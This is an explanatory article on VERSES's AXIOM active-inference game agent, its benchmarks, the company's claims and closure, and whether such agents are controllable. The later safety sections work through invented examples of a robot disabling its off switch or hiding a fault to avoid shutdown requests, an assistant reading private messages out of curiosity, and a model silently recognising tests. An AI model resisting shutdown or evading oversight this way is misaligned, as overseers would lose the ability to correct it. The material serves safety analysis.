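Removing information gain raises AXIOM's average in eight of the ten games, all except Bounce and Impact. Much of this could be chance, since the increase clearly exceeds the variation between runs only in Cross and Drive. Information gain seems to have helped in Bounce. The results don't suggest that it explains AXIOM's lead, though, since the version without it beats both rivals by just as much in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt.

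Heins and colleagues explain why seeking information can lower AXIOM's score. At first, AXIOM has little data on what happens when the player hits a car or a dog, so it assigns collisions a high expected information gain and steers the player into several. In Explode, information gain affects its choices only during the first few hundred steps.

In Cross, however, the agent without information gain scored −7 because it hit a few cars near the bottom and then stopped trying to cross. Its higher score therefore does not mean it played better. The version that never merged clusters treated each place on the road as new, which drew it upwards and helped it to cross. The standard version merged clusters early, which made moving up the road seem familiar, so it was more attracted to cars it had not yet hit.

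Curiosity also had little chance to help in this benchmark, because Heins and colleagues deliberately avoided games that depend on difficult exploration. They expect information gain to matter more in such games, for example when a player must find a hidden key before earning any points. That prediction is reasonable, but testing it would require different games.

Merging matters much more. Without it, AXIOM's score falls from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt, the two games in which the player moves freely around the screen and has to apply what happened in one place to another. The sum of AXIOM's average scores across all the games falls by about half without merging, though adding up averages from different games is only a rough measure.

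AXIOM's built-in assumptions are probably the most important factor in its success on Gameworld. It assumes that the screen contains separate objects, that they keep their colour and size, that they move in simple ways until something happens, and that they affect one another only when close. All of this is true of Gameworld by design. According to VERSES's blog post *AXIOM*, the objects are single-colour shapes that move in straight segments, at most one interaction happens per frame, and any reward arrives at the moment of interaction. The post says AXIOM's success "stems precisely from this alignment".

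The results for the version with a preset distance support the same conclusion. This version starts with one more fact about the game than standard AXIOM does, and its average is higher in nine of the ten games. But Heins and colleagues had to choose the distance to suit the game, while standard AXIOM used the same settings for all ten.

None of the altered versions removes the assumptions about objects, so the size of their contribution is unknown. Researchers could measure it by comparing AXIOM with a neural system that also works with objects. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* describes one candidate, OC-STORM, which learns a model of a game in terms of objects because models trained to reproduce pixels often miss small objects that matter. That could explain why DreamerV3 did so badly with Gameworld's small shapes. Heins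 and colleagues discuss OC-STORM but did not test against it. OC-STORM gets its objects with the help of a pretrained vision model, whereas AXIOM finds them for itself, so a fair comparison would have to give both systems the same objects.

The information term is only one part of active inference. AXIOM also updates its beliefs by lowering variational free energy, and it tracks its uncertainty about its clusters. But statisticians use the same method of updating beliefs for many purposes unrelated to active inference, and an agent that learns a model and then picks the plan with the highest predicted reward is doing a familiar kind of reinforcement learning. The Gameworld results therefore support modelling objects with flexible clusters more than they support active inference as a theory of how to act.

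AXIOM's object types also have a weakness, which Heins and colleagues exposed by changing the games halfway through. New shapes did little harm, but new colours often lowered AXIOM's score for a while, because it treated the recoloured objects as unfamiliar types and had to learn how they behaved. The company's blog post says that after such a change "the policy hardly falters". BBF seemed unaffected by either change, but it may have learned too little by then for its score to fall much.

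### How small and how fast?

AXIOM is certainly small. Depending on the game, it ended up with between 0.3 million and 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Its learning is also quick, but its planning is slow. These are the times per step on one Nvidia A100, a processor made for data centres:

| | Learning | Planning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXIOM | 18 ms | 252 to 534 ms | 270 to 552 ms |
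| BBF | 135 ms | none | 135 ms |
| DreamerV3 | 221 ms | 823 ms | 1,044 ms |

By these figures, AXIOM takes two to four times as long per step as BBF, although Heins and colleagues also say that each took about 30 minutes for 10,000 steps. The higher planning time is for 512 sampled sequences, the number used in the main test. Heins and colleagues found no significant loss of performance with only 64, so the lower planning time is realistic.

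The paper's subtitle, "Learning to Play Games in Minutes", refers to time in the game. A person who plays 10,000 steps in 12 minutes takes 72 milliseconds per step. AXIOM was too slow to keep up with a live game at that rate, even on this processor. It took about 2.5 times too long if a full run lasted 30 minutes, and about four to eight times too long by the times in the table. VERSES suggested that AXIOM's small size could make high-performance intelligence practical on low-power devices. Memory should not be an obstacle, but AXIOM would have to plan much faster on such a device than it did on an A100 in these tests, or plan much less.

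VERSES also claimed that AXIOM needed 39 times less processor time than DreamerV3 to become competent. By its figures, AXIOM took 3,175 steps and 0.16 hours, while DreamerV3 took 24,207 steps and 6.23 hours. AXIOM therefore averaged 181 milliseconds per step, which is consistent with the 30-minute figure but less than the lowest total in the table above.

*Verses' AXIOM* (Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal, 2025) reports times from a separate set of runs, averaging 475 milliseconds per step for AXIOM and 1,027 for DreamerV3. At those speeds, AXIOM's advantage over DreamerV3 would be about 16-fold. AXIOM would need 0.42 hours to become competent, compared with the 0.58 hours that VERSES gives for BBF, so the claimed 3.6-fold advantage over BBF would shrink to about 1.4-fold. These are rough estimates, because the number of steps varies by game and the separate timings may include some overhead.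 A 16-fold advantage would still be impressive, but it would come mostly from AXIOM needing fewer steps in games that suit it.

### What the outside check tested

Deshpande and Chauhan work for Soothsayer Analytics, a data-science firm, and the report lists Agrawal as a research assistant at VERSES. VERSES called their work an independent audit of the mathematics, code and results.

A replication ran AXIOM and DreamerV3 ten times on each game, and its averages were within a standard deviation of the original ones. This is useful evidence that the published scores are real and that others can reproduce them with the same code. AXIOM reached its final level of performance in under 2,950 steps in seven games and in under 5,800 in the other three.

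The rerun also confirms that AXIOM did not win every game. DreamerV3 scored higher in Cross (−29 compared with −67), Drive (−39 compared with −49) and Impact (204 compared with 188). Deshpande and colleagues describe DreamerV3's leads in Drive and Impact as marginal, within 1%. But the totals in their table differ by about 20% in Drive and 9% in Impact, though the Impact gap could be due to chance because scores varied widely between runs.

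They did not rerun BBF, the stronger rival in Drive, Explode and Fruits. They also did not add new games, give a neural system knowledge of objects, or adjust DreamerV3 to suit short games. Their report therefore supports the numbers but does not show whether the comparison was fair. The most useful check of fairness would be for researchers with no stake in AXIOM to choose both the games and the rivals.

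### Mastermind

VERSES had made strong claims before AXIOM. In December 2024 it tested Genius, its commercial product, on Mastermind, a game in which the player guesses a hidden row of coloured pegs. After each guess, the player learns how many pegs are the right colour in the right place and how many are the right colour in the wrong place.

VERSES (2024) announced that Genius had beaten OpenAI's o1-preview over a hundred games of Mastermind, solving all of them while o1-preview solved 71%. The company's longer account, *Genius Outperforms OpenAI Model in Code-Breaking Challenge, Mastermind*, adds that Genius was 140 times faster and 5,260 times cheaper.

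A second test soon followed against R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to VERSES's *Genius Outperforms DeepSeek R1 in Code-Breaking Challenge, Mastermind*, Genius again solved all 100 games, averaging 3.1 seconds per game, while R1 solved 45% within ten guesses. VERSES said Genius was 245 times faster and 779 times cheaper. The time figures seem to measure different things, because R1's stated average of 5 minutes 34 seconds per game is only about 108 times Genius's, and 100 games at that pace would take just over nine hours, not the 26 hours VERSES gives.

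The larger problem is the choice of rival, because ordinary programs have been very good at Mastermind for decades. The standard version has four pegs and six colours, which gives 1,296 (6⁴) possible codes. A program can list them all and, after each guess, cross out every code that does not fit the feedback. For example, if the first guess is two red pegs and two blue ones and the code contains neither colour, 256 (4⁴) codes remain. In 1977 the computer scientist Donald Knuth published a strategy that always picks a guess that leaves the fewest possible codes in the worst case. It never needs more than five guesses, and a modern computer can run it almost instantly.

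Any competent solver should therefore achieve a 100% success rate, whether or not it uses active inference. Mastermind suits active inference well, since a good guess reveals a lot about the code. But a program can choose informative guesses without the free-energy principle, so VERSES would have needed to compare Genius with such a program to show that its method added anything.

The tests showed that two language models of the time were unreliable and expensive when they reasoned through a puzzle that a short program can solve. A comparison with a current model that can write and run its own solver would be a better test of Genius.

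### Atari games

In 2024 VERSES published a plan to test active inference on established benchmarks. Its researchers said they would stop arguing with other scientists about the principles and mathematics, and accepted that critics were right to ask for working systems. The plan began with standard image collections, such as MNIST, and ended with Melting Pot, a contest for groups of cooperating agents. The most important test was Atari 100k, in which a system has 100,000 steps to learn each of 26 classic games. VERSES hoped to share results by the end of that year, and also proposed a harder version of the test with 10,000 steps.

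In January 2025, VERSES published an early result in the post *Achieving Human-Level Atari Gameplay with Object-Centric Priors and Active Inference*, which reports almost perfect play in Pong after 10,000 steps. VERSES compared its system with IRIS, a neural system that learns a model of the game. It said its system was much smaller, needed far less computing time, and was competitive with IRIS after 10,000 steps even in its worst runs. It also acknowledged that the results varied a lot with the random seed. The post shows the system tracking objects in Boxing and Freeway as well, but gives scores only for Pong.

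Pong has a ball, two paddles and simple movements, so it is close to ideal for a system that assumes separate objects and straight paths. A good result in Pong is weak evidence of how the system would perform in the other 25 games. VERSES also planned to exclude games with very rare rewards or long storylines from its 10,000-step challenge, arguing that people could not learn them in 12 minutes either.

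Five months later, Gameworld replaced the Atari tests. In its blog post on AXIOM, VERSES justified the change by saying that researchers cannot easily alter an Atari game to see how a system adapts, and that some games have odd features. In Kaboom!, the penalty for missing bombs arrives long after the mistake, and in Pong the ball sometimes disappears. VERSES considered Gameworld a good tool for studying how AXIOM works because it is easier to control and its results are easier to interpret.

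Gameworld is less suited to showing that AXIOM can compete with deep learning in general. Many real tasks have delayed consequences and objects that vanish from view, and Gameworld leaves these out, which removes much of what makes learning hard. Other researchers had also spent years improving their systems on Atari, whereas BBF and DreamerV3 were tested on Gameworld with settings developed for other games.

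In June 2025 VERSES added a note to its original plan, in which it said it had delivered what it promised and listed nine publications. The list includes the Pong result, the Mastermind tests and Gameworld, which is called an "Atari Challenge" in one title. No title on the list mentions Atari 100k or Melting Pot. At about the same time, Heins and colleagues described Atari as a more complex domain for future work, so AXIOM had not yet passed the test VERSES had set for itself.

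### Household robots and ARC-AGI-3

VERSES also applied active inference to robots. A summary of its research describes a project on long rearrangement tasks, in which a mobile robot has to move objects around a home. The researchers tested the system in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces. VERSES says the work shows that perception, a world model and planning can work together in one system over many steps. The summary gives no success rates.

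This kind of task would be a harder test than Gameworld because a robot has to find its way, pick things up and recover from mistakes. As with the Towers of Hanoi, a fair comparison would give both robots the same information about the objects and the same ready-made grasping skills. Even then, success in a simulator does not guarantee success in a real kitchen, where objects slip and the lighting changes.

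In the summary, VERSES also says that Gameworld has "direct, strong relevance" to ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions that the company planned to attempt. Both tests reward agents that learn quickly from few actions. But Gameworld gives AXIOM a reward as soon as something good happens, while an agent in ARC-AGI-3 has to work out what counts as winning. AXIOM's planner relies on predicted rewards, so it would have only curiosity to guide it until it first completed a level. This would have made ARC-AGI-3 a much better test of active inference than Gameworld, and it was the kind of outside test that AXIOM needed. The summary contains no ARC-AGI-3 score, and VERSES ended its AI research three months after the games came out.

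### The end of AI research at VERSES

On 18 June 2026, VERSES (2026) announced that it would stop all AI research and development and look for other business. It cited limited capital, financial market conditions, the state of its products and how long they would take to earn revenue. David Scott, who had become interim chief executive in February, said the company was already extremely short of cash by then. Over the next four months, VERSES tried to raise money, merge with another company or sell assets, but could not complete a deal.

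Karl Friston, the company's chief scientist, resigned, and the announcement gives no reason. The president and the chief technology officer also left, after disagreements with the board over unpaid wages and other matters. The next day the stock exchange Cboe Canada suspended trading in the company's shares and began a 90-day review of its listing, as Stockwatch's *Verses AI suspended by Cboe* (2026) reports. At the last share price, the company was worth about C$3.7 million.

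The closure shows that VERSES could not persuade investors or buyers to pay for the years of work still needed. It is also weak evidence against the products. In 2025 VERSES said that AXIOM could be more reliable and much cheaper than existing AI, and that it expected to include AXIOM in future versions of Genius. If Genius had already offered such savings on tasks that businesses cared about, it would probably have been easier to sell. But companies also fail because of poor management, bad timing or not knowing how to market a product.

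The closure of VERSES is weak evidence about AXIOM's method. The company closed before publishing a thorough test on richer games, so nobody has shown that the approach breaks down there. Its troubles do not change AXIOM's scores in Gold and Hunt. Commercial success would not have proved the method sound either, just as heavy investment in large language models does not settle whether scaling will continue to work.

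The main loss is a team with the resources to try AXIOM on larger problems. Heins and colleagues had said the next problem was to have AXIOM discover suitable assumptions about objects from data, instead of relying on those its designers built in. Until it can, someone has to decide in advance what kind of world AXIOM will operate in. VERSES had also begun to break complex objects into parts, such as a car into its wheels, body and windows, so that AXIOM could handle more detailed images. It had demonstrated this on a version of Explode but had not published scores.

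Other researchers can take up this work. AXIOM's code is public under a licence for academic research, and Gameworld's licence lets anyone reuse and change the games. Several of AXIOM's developers also had posts at the University of Sussex, the Technical University of Dresden or University College London. Research on active inference does not depend on VERSES, since other groups developed the RxInfer toolbox and the robot-control method AICON. University teams probably cannot afford to build a general-purpose rival to large neural networks, but they should be able to run OC-STORM on Gameworld, or AXIOM on all 26 Atari games.

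## Is an active-inference agent easier to understand and control?

Supporters of active inference say it would make AI safer and help it learn faster. They argue that people can read and edit an agent's beliefs and preferences, that uncertainty makes the agent cautious, and that the agent can learn what people want and act accordingly. The first claim is true of small, hand-built models, but much less so of large or learned ones. The other two depend on the agent's preferences, just as the safety of a reinforcement-learning agent depends on its reward. Few experiments have tested any of these claims, and apparently none have tested whether such an agent would let people switch it off.

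### The arguments for safety

Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* that an auditor can see which belief, such as "the prize is on the left", led to an agent's choice, because the designer labels the parts of its generative model. They also propose an agent with three levels: the lowest chooses actions, the middle controls attention, and the top tracks where attention is directed. Each level treats the beliefs of the level below as data, so the agent can report how sure it was. A language model would then put the report into ordinary sentences. The paper does not test the design, and all seven authors were affiliated with VERSES.

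Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) make the other two arguments in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*. They say that expected free energy makes an agent avoid outcomes that its preferences assign a low probability, and explore until it can judge the risks. For example, an assistant might ask what a user means before starting work.

They also define a person's well-being at a given time as

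well-being = ln P(d) = −harm

where d is what the person has experienced and P is the person's own model of the world. In active inference that model contains the person's preferences, so a high P(d) means that life is going as the person thinks it should. An agent would learn this model and then act to keep the person's harm low. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that no agent can yet learn other agents' models in the way this requires.

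### How much can people read?

In the T-shaped maze, an auditor can look up the agent's 79% belief that the prize is on the left, change it and recalculate the agent's choice. That is an advantage over a network whose numbers have no stated meaning. But Wen, an IBM researcher who supports active inference, objects in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (2025) that in complex environments, preferences stored as tables of numbers are no more transparent than a network's weights. Even in the maze, adding ten yes-or-no facts produces a table with about 268 million labelled entries, too many for anyone to read.

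Learned states are harder to interpret because someone has to name them afterwards, and the name may not fit, as happened with DeepProbLog's digits. AXIOM's clusters record readable quantities such as position and distance, but there can be thousands of clusters. Any parts of the model that designers replace with neural networks are as opaque as any other network.

Having a language model explain the agent's beliefs does not solve this, because a fluent explanation may not match the beliefs. Wen's untested proposal goes further by writing the beliefs and preferences themselves as sentences for a language model to reason about. Wen acknowledges that such a model could learn to produce safe-sounding text that has little to do with its behaviour.

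Even correctly labelled preferences can mislead. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026), the agents had a list of preferences, but a separate module calculated payoffs and chose their actions. The paper discloses this, but an auditor who read only the list would not have seen what determined the agents' actions.

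### Where the preferences come from

Editable preferences help only if someone knows which preferences to write. Suppose a designer tells a cleaning robot to prefer observing a clean floor. The robot could satisfy that preference by mopping the floor or by pointing its camera at a clean patch. Rewards have the same problem.

Some agents learn their preferences by counting what they experience, just as they learn the other probabilities in their model. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021) describes such agents. *Active inference* (2019), a comparison with reinforcement learning, uses the method for agents that start with no preference between outcomes.

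This can turn whatever is familiar into a goal. Suppose a household robot starts with a count of one for "quiet house" and one for "noisy house". After nine noisy days and one quiet day, the counts are ten for noisy and two for quiet, so the robot gives noise a preference of 83%, even if nobody in the house likes noise.

In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) instead have the agent learn its preferences from experts. They relate this to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a reward from someone's behaviour. Expert behaviour is a better guide than familiarity, but it includes mistakes and habits, and an expert may never have faced the situation that matters most.

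Learning also fails if the agent misreads its situation. Da Costa and colleagues point out in their earlier paper on reward maximisation that if an agent infers the wrong states, it adds to the wrong counts. A robot that mistakes a room with a sleeping person for an empty one could learn that people don't mind vacuuming at night.

### Caution and curiosity

The argument about caution is partly right. An agent whose preferences give accidents a probability of 1% will avoid a plan with a 20% chance of one. But because the risk term is lowest when the predicted outcomes match the preferences exactly, a plan with a 1% chance of an accident scores slightly better than a plan with no chance of one. The agent also has no reason to be careful about harms that its preferences leave out.

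Curiosity can make an agent intrusive. Suppose an assistant is trying to work out which of two equally likely things a user wants. Asking gives the right answer 90% of the time, for an information gain of 0.37. Reading the user's private messages would reveal the answer with certainty, for a gain of 0.69. If the plans are otherwise equal, the assistant will favour reading the messages unless its preferences count the intrusion as a loss of more than 0.32. AXIOM did something similar, but harmless, when it steered its player into cars partly to learn what would happen.

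Designers can weaken or remove the information term. *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) suggests reversing its sign where safety is critical, so that the score favours predictable outcomes. But an agent that avoids learning has less reason to ask the clarifying questions that supporters count as a safety benefit.

### A gatekeeper for simulated cars

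Walters and colleagues also ran the most direct safety experiment so far. Their gatekeeper is a program that predicts how dangerous a car's next moves will be and can make the car drive more carefully. The gatekeeper has access to the preferences of the people in charge, but the car's own driving program does not. This is meant to stop an agent from exploiting flaws in a stated goal.

The gatekeeper summarises each moment of driving as a loss, L. The loss is lowest when the car is near its target speed and is not closing fast on its neighbours, and a crash adds a large fixed penalty. The gatekeeper converts losses into preferences in the same way as rewards, so that smaller losses are more desirable. Walters and colleagues dropped the usual information term because their gatekeepers could observe everything in the simulation. That leaves

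risk = Σ γ^t × expected loss at step t

where γ gives less weight to later steps. This is ordinary expected loss, as they acknowledge, so the experiment doesn't test anything specific to active inference.

The simulated road had 24 cars. Twelve were background traffic that changed lanes aggressively. The other twelve started with a "Hotshot" driving style, which tolerates tailgating and risky lane changes, and gatekeepers could switch some or all of them to a "Defensive" style. Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, each ten steps long, and averaged its car's risk with that of nearby cars. It switched the car to Defensive when the average rose above 2.2, and back to Hotshot when it fell below 1.8. The gap between the thresholds prevented constant switching.

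Walters and colleagues ran each arrangement 1,200 times, for up to 80 steps. With gatekeepers on all twelve cars, crashes were about as frequent as with permanently Defensive cars in the first half of a run, then became more frequent. Speeds in the first half were close to those of Hotshot cars, and around step 25 the average loss was clearly lower than with either fixed style. With gatekeepers on only four cars, there were slightly fewer crashes than with none. Typically, 10% to 40% of the twelve cars drove defensively at any time. Walters and colleagues plot the crashes but do not state the rates.

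The gatekeepers therefore balanced speed and safety well, but permanently Defensive driving was still safest. The averaging could also hide danger. If one car had a risk of 3.0 and its two neighbours had 1.5 each, the average would be 2.0, and the dangerous car would stay in Hotshot. Unlike a shield, which would block an action that could lead to a crash, this gatekeeper allows the action if its expected loss is low enough.

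The simulation leaves out most of what makes real driving hard. The gatekeepers had complete information, an accurate simulator for predicting the future, and a loss that the researchers assumed was correct. The cars followed fixed rules and did not learn, so they could not try to exploit the gatekeepers, and hiding the preferences made no difference. A useful follow-up would add faulty sensors and learning drivers, and compare the gatekeepers with a simple rule such as slowing down when another car is close.

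### Predicting people is not caring about them

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues tested whether an agent that models others will treat them well. Their agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each agent scored an action by

(1 − λ) × its own expected payoff + λ × its partner's expected payoff

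where the researchers set λ, the weight on the partner's payoff, by hand.

Two agents that learned to predict each other never cooperated with each other when both had λ = 0, but both cooperated in 95% of rounds when both had λ = 0.6. This supports part of the claim about control, since changing one readable number changed behaviour in the expected direction. But it also shows that understanding another agent does not make an agent benevolent. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues concede this and say that an agent could use its understanding to manipulate people.

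The caring agents were easy to exploit. Against a partner that always defected, an agent with λ = 0.6 predicted the defections almost perfectly and cooperated anyway, earning nothing while its partner earned 5 points a round. The payoffs explain why. If q is the predicted chance that the partner will cooperate, cooperating beats defecting by

5λ − 1 − q

With λ = 0.6, this is positive whatever the partner does. With λ = 0.3, it is positive if the agent expects defection (q = 0) and negative if it expects cooperation (q = 1). The agent therefore favours cooperating with partners it expects to defect and defecting against those it expects to cooperate. Few designers would guess this from "30% concern for others". The researchers suggest making λ depend on how the partner behaves. They also say that any design that separates predicting a partner from valuing its payoff should give similar results,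 so the findings are not specific to active inference.

An agent that cares about people also needs a good definition of their welfare. Under the definition that Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues use, people who have come to expect pain could count as better off in pain, because the pain fits their model. Supporters can reply that people also have deeper expectations, such as staying healthy. The agent would then have to distinguish what people want from what they are merely used to.

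### Would it let people switch it off?

An agent with almost any goal has some reason to keep running, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes active-inference agents as having a "survival instinct", because leaving their preferred conditions raises their free energy. An Alignment Forum post, *Active Inference as a formalisation of instrumental convergence*, equates minimising expected free energy with instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as survival. That claim is too strong, because whether minimising expected free energy leads an agent to seek those means depends on its preferences.

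Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A robot will end the day either working or switched off. It can disable its off switch, leave the switch alone or switch itself off. It will see the outcome clearly, so there is no ambiguity and its score is the risk alone:

score = p ln(p / c) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − c))

Here p is the chance of ending the day switched off under a given plan, and c is the preference for that outcome. Disabling the switch makes p zero, and switching itself off makes p one. Lower scores are better:

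| Preference for being off | Chance that people press the switch | Disable it | Leave it alone | Switch itself off | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 0.01 | 0.43 | 4.61 | Disable it |
| 20% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 1.61 | Leave it alone |
| 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 1.15 | 1.61 | Disable it |
| 50% | 90% | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.69 | Leave it alone |
| 80% | 20% | 1.61 | 0.83 | 0.22 | Switch itself off |

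A designer who mainly wants the robot to work might choose the setting in the first row, which leads the robot to disable the switch. With a 20% preference for being off, the robot accepts an occasional shutdown, but it disables the switch if the chance that people will press it exceeds 50%. It therefore resists when people are most likely to want it off. With a 50% preference, it leaves the switch alone but no longer prefers working to being off.

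Preferences that take people's requests into account work better. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that agents that care about respecting human preferences are unlikely to be indifferent to evading a shutdown order. Suppose the designer sets the robot's preferences to 48% for "nobody asked, and the robot kept working", 48% for "someone asked, and the robot stopped", and 2% for each of the other two combinations. If there is a 90% chance of a request, leaving the switch alone scores 0.41, switching itself off scores 0.73 and disabling the switch scores 3.27, where lower is better. Leaving the switch alone is also best if the chance is 20%.

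However, a designer who wants requests to be rare may change the two main preferences to 80% and 16%. With a 90% chance of a request, leaving everything alone then scores 1.35. If the robot can prevent the request, for example by hiding a fault, doing so scores 0.22. The robot would therefore try to prevent people from ordering it to stop, although it would obey if they did.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) makes this point more generally. A goal of protecting human welfare rules out killing people but still allows an agent to manage them so that they never use their power to intervene. The argument applies to agents that treat their goal as settled. An agent that is unsure what its goal should be can do better by letting people intervene.

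*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses an agent that accounts for possible error in its estimate of what is valuable. Suppose a robot assigns a 60% chance to its plan being worth 10 points to people and a 40% chance to its being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Leaving the decision to a person who knows whether the plan is good is worth 6, so the robot should keep the switch working. If it is 99% sure the plan is good and the person decides wrongly one time in five, acting is worth 9.8, more than the 7.9 from letting the person decide.

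This is probably the best reply from supporters of active inference. Their agents already represent uncertainty, so a designer could make "what people want" a hidden state and treat a press of the switch as evidence about it. But the agent has less reason to protect the switch as it becomes more certain of what people want, or if it can find that out in another way.

Supporters' proposals do not settle whether people could control an active-inference agent. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues sketch a version of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics in which a robot that wants to reduce harm might learn to protect itself, since it has to exist to help. It would also do what it thought best for people even when they ordered otherwise, so the researchers suggest limiting its powers until it understands people well enough. Wen claims that the drive to reduce surprise makes an agent responsive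 to correction, but also expects self-preservation to emerge. As a safeguard, Wen would require agents to state such goals in plain language, which works only if they do so honestly.

Wen proposes measuring how agents respond to human feedback mid-task, but reports no results. Researchers could use the definition in *SurvAIval* (2026), which counts an agent as preserving itself if it prevents, delays or reverses its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever reason it gives. The benchmark is for tool-using AI agents, but its definition would work equally well for an active-inference robot.

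### Compared with looking inside large networks

The case for active inference relies partly on a contrast with unreadable "black box" networks, and that contrast has become weaker. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) finds it useful to describe highly capable language models as holding beliefs, and offers ways to measure those beliefs. Other tools work on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to earlier layers to show its candidate words partway through the computation.

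Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that turns activations into readable text. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains that one language model describes an activation in words and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. In large models, the reconstruction captures 60% to 80% of the activation's variation. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found signs that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, such signs appeared on 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark.

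*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that the method has also helped AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, sometimes without access to the model's training data. But the descriptions include false claims about the text the model was reading, and further training does not make these less frequent. An auditor therefore has to confirm important findings in other ways.

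A small active-inference model is still much easier to read accurately. Its 79% belief about the prize is the number it uses, so nobody has to reconstruct it. It is also easier to edit, because a designer can change one preference and calculate the effect. The tools for large networks are less accurate, but people can use them on systems that already write software and prove theorems. Nobody has shown that an active-inference agent could do such work and remain as readable as the maze model.
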